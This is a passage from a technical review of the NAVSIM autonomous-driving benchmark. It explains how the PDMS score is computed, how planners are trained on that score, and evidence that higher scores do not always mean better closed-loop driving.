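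Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found a similar failure in Alpamayo-1.5, a model that reasons in text before it plans. They tested it in scenes reconstructed from real drives. In 24 scenes, the model had to brake for a car that had stopped ahead, and it hit the car in 13. In related tests with CARLA obstacles, its internal representation almost always encoded the obstacle, but its planned speed depended mainly on how fast it had been going. When the researchers used the stopped car's position to steer planning, without retraining the model, it avoided all the collisions, so it was capable of braking in time. Its failure resembles the reliance on ego status seen on nuScenes more than PlanT 2.0's recognition of scripted scenes.

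## When planners are trained on the score itself

Most of the planners discussed so far learned to imitate a human or a rule-based driver, and their designers used the benchmark's scoring formula only to test or tune them. With NAVSIM, designers can train a planner directly on the formula. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the benchmark to avoid the problems with displacement error. Its score largely avoids them, but a higher score may no longer mean better driving once planners are trained to raise it.

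### How NAVSIM scores a plan

The planner gets real camera images and lidar scans, its ego status, and a command to go left, right or straight on. The software takes the command from the mapped route 20 metres ahead, not from what the human driver did next. The planner then commits to one trajectory for the next four seconds. A standard controller and a simple vehicle model carry it out while the other road users replay their recorded motion, and the software computes the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

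PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

The formula is based on the one PDM-Closed uses to choose among its own proposals. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues define the formula's terms in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical plan that covers 18 metres where PDM-Closed could safely have covered 24.

| Part | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | 0 after hitting a road user, ½ after hitting a static object, otherwise 1 | 1 |
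| DAC, drivable area | 0 if any corner of the car leaves it, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| EP, progress | distance along the route as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely cover | 0.75 |
| TTC, time to collision | 0 if the car would hit something within 0.9 s at its current speed and heading, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| C, comfort | 0 if acceleration, jerk or turning exceeds a limit, otherwise 1 | 1 |

The plan scores (3.75 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 90 out of 100. If the car came too close to the one ahead, TTC would be 0 and the score would be 48. If one corner of the car crossed the road edge, the plan would score 0.

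The designers also removed easy scenes. On unfiltered recordings, a constant-velocity planner, which holds its speed and heading, scored 79 and the human driver scored 91. The designers dropped every scene where the constant-velocity planner scored above 80. They also dropped scenes where the human scored below 80, which often had faulty labels. The roughly 12,000 test scenes that remain are called navtest. On these scenes, the constant-velocity planner scores 20.6, a network given only ego status 65.6, UniAD 83.4, TransFuser 84.0, and the human 94.8.

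UniAD's post-processing, which sent more plans across the road edge on nuScenes, significantly lowers its PDMS, as Dauner and colleagues report. Their figures with and without it are 75.2 and 83.4. (The labels in their table are the wrong way round, judging by the text.)

*NAVSIM* compared PDMS with closed-loop driving by running 151 planners in nuPlan's simulator. For every type of planner, PDMS correlated with the closed-loop score better than nuPlan's open-loop score did. Some of this agreement arises because PDMS reimplements most of nuPlan's closed-loop formula. The correlation shows that the score of one four-second plan predicts the score of a longer simulation fairly well, but it is weak evidence that the formula captures good driving. *NAVSIM* also warns that a high PDMS doesn't always mean a high closed-loop score.

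### Two ways to train on the score

A recording contains only one human trajectory per scene, but the software can compute PDMS for any trajectory, even one nobody drove. A planner can therefore learn from each training scene which of many possible plans would score well.

Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge, learns to predict the sub-scores:

1. Its designers choose a fixed set of trajectories.
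2. They simulate these trajectories in each training scene and record the sub-scores.
3. The network learns to predict the sub-scores from its sensor data, along with how closely each trajectory resembles the human's.
4. In the test, it combines the predictions into one number for each trajectory and selects the best.

Unlike PDM-Closed, which calculates its candidates' scores from the true positions of other road users, Hydra-MDP has to predict those scores from sensor data. Hydra-MDP scored 92.7 in the challenge, compared with 87.5 for the runner-up and 84.8 for TransFuser, the planner it extends.

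Newer planners generate their own candidate trajectories. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner called DriveSTA on variations of the human's trajectory, which they made by bending and stretching it in each training scene. They simulated the variations and used the best as extra examples to imitate. They used both good and bad variations to train a second part of the network to predict scores.

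In the test, DriveSTA proposes 64 trajectories and follows the one with the highest predicted score. In its first training stage, the best of the 64 averaged 99.8 and the one it chose averaged 94.8, so almost all the lost points came from choosing badly. Hiding the video input from the score predictor lowered the final model's score by between 3.2 and 4.4 points, so its choice depends on the video.

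The other method is reinforcement learning. The planner samples several plans for a recorded scene, the software scores them, and training makes the plans with above-average scores more likely. If four plans score 90, 90, 60 and 0, the average is 60, so the first two become more likely and the last less likely. If all four leave the road, they all score zero and the planner learns nothing. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a drawback of training directly on NAVSIM's revised score, which can be zero for even more reasons.

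*LaWanle* notes that most training of either kind uses situations from the recorded human drive, not those the planner's own driving would lead to.

Designers can also use the score without retraining the planner. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a search, called TOAD, to an existing planner. TOAD varies the planner's proposals, predicts the scores of the new trajectories, and focuses on the most promising ones over several rounds.

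### Scores above the human reference

By November 2026, several planners had passed the human score of 94.8 on navtest. The planners' scores in the table come from Rao and colleagues, and the two reference rows come from *TerraTransfer++* (2026). "Scale" and "Pro" mark versions trained on additional data.

| Driver or planner | No collision | On road | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
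| DriveSTA-Scale | 99.3 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| FPD-Drive-Pro | 99.3 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| DriveSTA | 99.2 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 92.9 | 95.1 |
| Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 99.9 | 89.1 |

The human loses points almost only on progress, since (5 × 0.875 + 5 + 2) / 12 is 0.948. The human's safety scores are perfect because the designers removed every scene where the human scored below 80, and a collision, a road departure or a failed time-to-collision check limits a plan to 58 points.

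The planners that outscore the human make more progress but fail more often. Judging by its sub-scores, DriveSTA-Scale has at-fault collisions in at least about 80 of the 12,146 scenes and leaves the road in about 110, while the human does neither in any scene. Its extra progress adds about 2.5 points to its score, more than the failures take away. Most people would not call this better driving than the human's, even allowing for scenes chosen in the human's favour.

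A planner can make more progress while driving worse. NAVSIM measures progress against how far PDM-Closed could get, and PDM-Closed scores below the human driver because it collides more. *DriveCritic* (2025) examined human drives that scored poorly under NAVSIM's revised formula and found that the drivers often had good reason to slow down or move over within their lane. A planner that doesn't slow down in such a scene can score higher than the driver who did.

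The margins are also small. Rao and colleagues trained each version once and reported the checkpoint that scored highest on the benchmark itself, which biases the result slightly upwards. Chance differences between training runs may matter less, since *CLOVER* (2026), whose planner scores 94.5, reports that three runs differed by less than 0.02 points.

It's unclear whether any planner beats the human under the revised formula. *SimWAM* (2026) gives the human 90.3 on navtest, and the best planner that Rao and colleagues list has 91.7. But the human's sub-scores in *SimWAM* combine to about 94. *CLOVER* describes a change to the official code that may explain the discrepancy.

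### Perturbed restarts in NAVSIM v2

The first version of NAVSIM always starts the planner from where the human driver was, so it can't test whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second stage to test this.

The researchers reconstructed each scene in 3D from its recording and rendered camera images from new starting points around the place the human reached after four seconds. The starting points are up to 2 metres to either side and 5 metres apart along the road, with different headings and speeds. The planner makes a four-second plan from each. The other vehicles now react in both stages, using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

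The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by a weighted average of the second-stage scores. Starting points closer to where the planner's first plan ended get more weight. A starting point half a metre away gets 29% of the weight of one exactly there, and a point one metre away gets less than 1%.

The revised formula, the Extended PDM Score (EPDMS), also covers more aspects of driving. It adds multipliers for driving into oncoming traffic and running a red light, and its weighted average now includes lane keeping and the consistency of successive plans. EPDMS doesn't penalise a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene. This removes many false alarms, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it could hide real failures, since human driving isn't always safe.

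Cao and colleagues compared a reduced version of the score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.83 with one stage and 0.89 with two, so the second stage raised the share of variance explained from about 70% to 80%. The two-stage version needs about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 in an eight-second closed-loop simulation.

The rendered images seem to add little to the difficulty of the second stage. A camera-only version of TransFuser scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered images from the same positions. It scored only 44.2 from the displaced starting points, so its main difficulty was starting somewhere the human driver had not been.

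On navhard, the difficult scenes used for the new ranking, PDM-Closed still led in March 2026 with 56.6. DrivoR, a camera-based planner trained on simulated scores, had 54.5. The camera-only TransFuser had 25.1, and a network with only ego status had 14.1. Rao and colleagues report that DriveZero-Scale had reached 57.1 by November.

*Comfortably Stuck* points out that even in the second version, the planner never revises a plan while the car is following it. The correlation of 0.89 also comes from rule-based planners and networks trained to imitate human driving. Some of the rule-based planners were variants of PDM-Closed, which optimises a similar formula, but none of the networks had been trained on the score. The correlation could be weaker for networks trained on it.

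### Higher scores without better driving

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *When the Score Becomes the Target*. They compared two versions of released planners, one trained by imitation and the other trained further by reinforcement learning with PDMS or a close variant as the reward. They ran both versions on NAVSIM and in closed loop, on 288 difficult scenes where the planner replanned every half second. Each cell shows the score before and after reinforcement learning, scaled to 100.

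| Planner | NAVSIM v1 | Lane keeping | NAVSIM v2, two stages | Closed loop, with controller | Closed loop, exact playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 27.8 → 27.0 | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 26.3 → 25.5 | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 30.3 → 30.6 | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
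| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 17.8 → 25.7 | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

The first three planners gain about 3 or 4 points on NAVSIM v1, but their changes under the full v2 test are small enough to be chance. Reinforcement learning made them better at staying on the road in both stages of v2. It also made their successive plans much less consistent, which the original formula doesn't measure. ReCogDrive-2B's first-stage consistency score fell from 76 to 33.

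The original formula has several such gaps. For example, it gives no weight to driving against the traffic, because NAVSIM's designers had technical problems with that sub-score. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans that differed mainly in direction. The wrong-way plans travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, yet their average PDMS differed from that of the right-way plans by only 0.002 points out of 100. Compliance with the driving direction fell slightly in both ReCogDrive models after reinforcement learning.

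The comfort score hardly distinguishes between planners, since only 0.14% of the plans failed it. One reason is that the controller smooths a plan before the software scores it. After reinforcement learning, another planner, DiffusionDrive, planned paths with about three times as much zigzagging. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed its paths, at least 70% of the zigzagging disappeared, but PDMS changed by less than a point. The score therefore neither rewarded the zigzagging nor penalized it enough to discourage it.

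The effect of reinforcement learning on closed-loop results depends on how the simulator moves the car. With a controller and vehicle model like NAVSIM's, all four planners improved. With exact playback, which moves the car exactly along the planned path at the planned speed, NoRD improved but the other three got much worse. Qwen-Drive left the road in 111 of the 288 scenes, up from 26 before reinforcement learning.

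Qwen-Drive's plans show how this can happen. In an earlier playback test, most of its plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But the next plan raised the planned speed for that same moment by 2.2 m/s on average, so the car never slowed down as planned. With a controller, these upward revisions averaged only 0.6 m/s. When the researchers made the car follow its first plan throughout, switching to playback barely changed the score, so the failure seems to come from replanning.

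The reversal shows that the gain depends on a controller similar to the one used to score these planners' plans in training, and a real car's controller may behave differently. But exact playback is less realistic than using a controller, because a real car can't jump to a planned speed, so the reversal doesn't show that the planners would drive worse on the road.

High scores on the two versions of NAVSIM don't always go together either. *DriveTTO* (2026) lists six planners with TOAD's search added, and the rank correlation between their navtest and navhard scores is only 0.2. One planner scores 94.5 on navtest but 45.7 on navhard, the lowest navhard score of the six, while another scores 88.6 and 49.7. This is weak evidence because there are only six planners, and navhard has harder scenes than navtest as well as different scoring.

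There is even less evidence from human judgement. None of these studies asked people to rate a planner's driving before and after training on the score. *DriveCritic* collected preferences between pairs of trajectories, but according to *DriveJudge* (2026), the language model GPT-4 made those labels and people then verified them.

### Gains that carry over to closed loop

Training on the score need not cause a trade-off. NoRD improved on every test in the table, perhaps because its imitation-trained version was weak enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. TOAD's result is almost the reverse of a benchmark exploit. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, its search raised DrivoR's navtest score by only 0.1 points, but raised the closed-loop score from 84.3 to 91.6 with a controller and from 76.1 to 85.4 with playback.

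Comparisons between planners also suggest that NAVSIM scores reflect closed-loop driving better than critics claim. *Lao Siji* (2026) concludes that the relationship is weak, but across the nine planner versions for which Rao and colleagues report both measures, the rank correlation between PDMS on navtest and route completion in HUGSIM is about 0.85. Route completion is a better check than HUGSIM's overall score, which takes its criteria from NAVSIM. Four of the nine planners are versions of DriveSTA, so the results aren't all independent.

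Even when a benchmark ranks planners correctly, the best of them may still drive badly. DriveSTA-Scale scores 95.6 on navtest, above the human, but in HUGSIM it completes only 56% of its route on average, ranging from 85% on easy routes to 38% on hard ones. Some of the failures may come from HUGSIM's use of reconstructed images, but a high score on four-second plans is clearly weak evidence that a planner can finish a difficult route.

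Wang and colleagues looked at which parts of PDMS best predict the driving score on Bench2Drive. Across their eight planners, progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with that score, and avoiding collisions had only 0.45, probably because almost all of the planners scored above 98 on avoiding them. SafeDrive, the main exception to the overall pattern, has the best safety sub-scores and the third-highest PDMS but ranks fifth in closed loop.

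Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which leads to penalties for driving slowly. That explanation is doubtful because the Bench2Drive scores they use leave out those penalties. VADv2 also makes less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM, yet its driving score is 76 and SafeDrive's is 67.

Two studies trained a planner further and then tested it in closed loop. *DriveReward* (2026) used a model's prediction of PDMS as the reward, and the planner's driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested ReCogDrive on a full-size vehicle. The original model completed one of five trials without the safety driver braking to avoid a collision. After further open-loop training, it completed four of five. If the training had no effect, an improvement at least this large would occur by chance about one time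 in ten.
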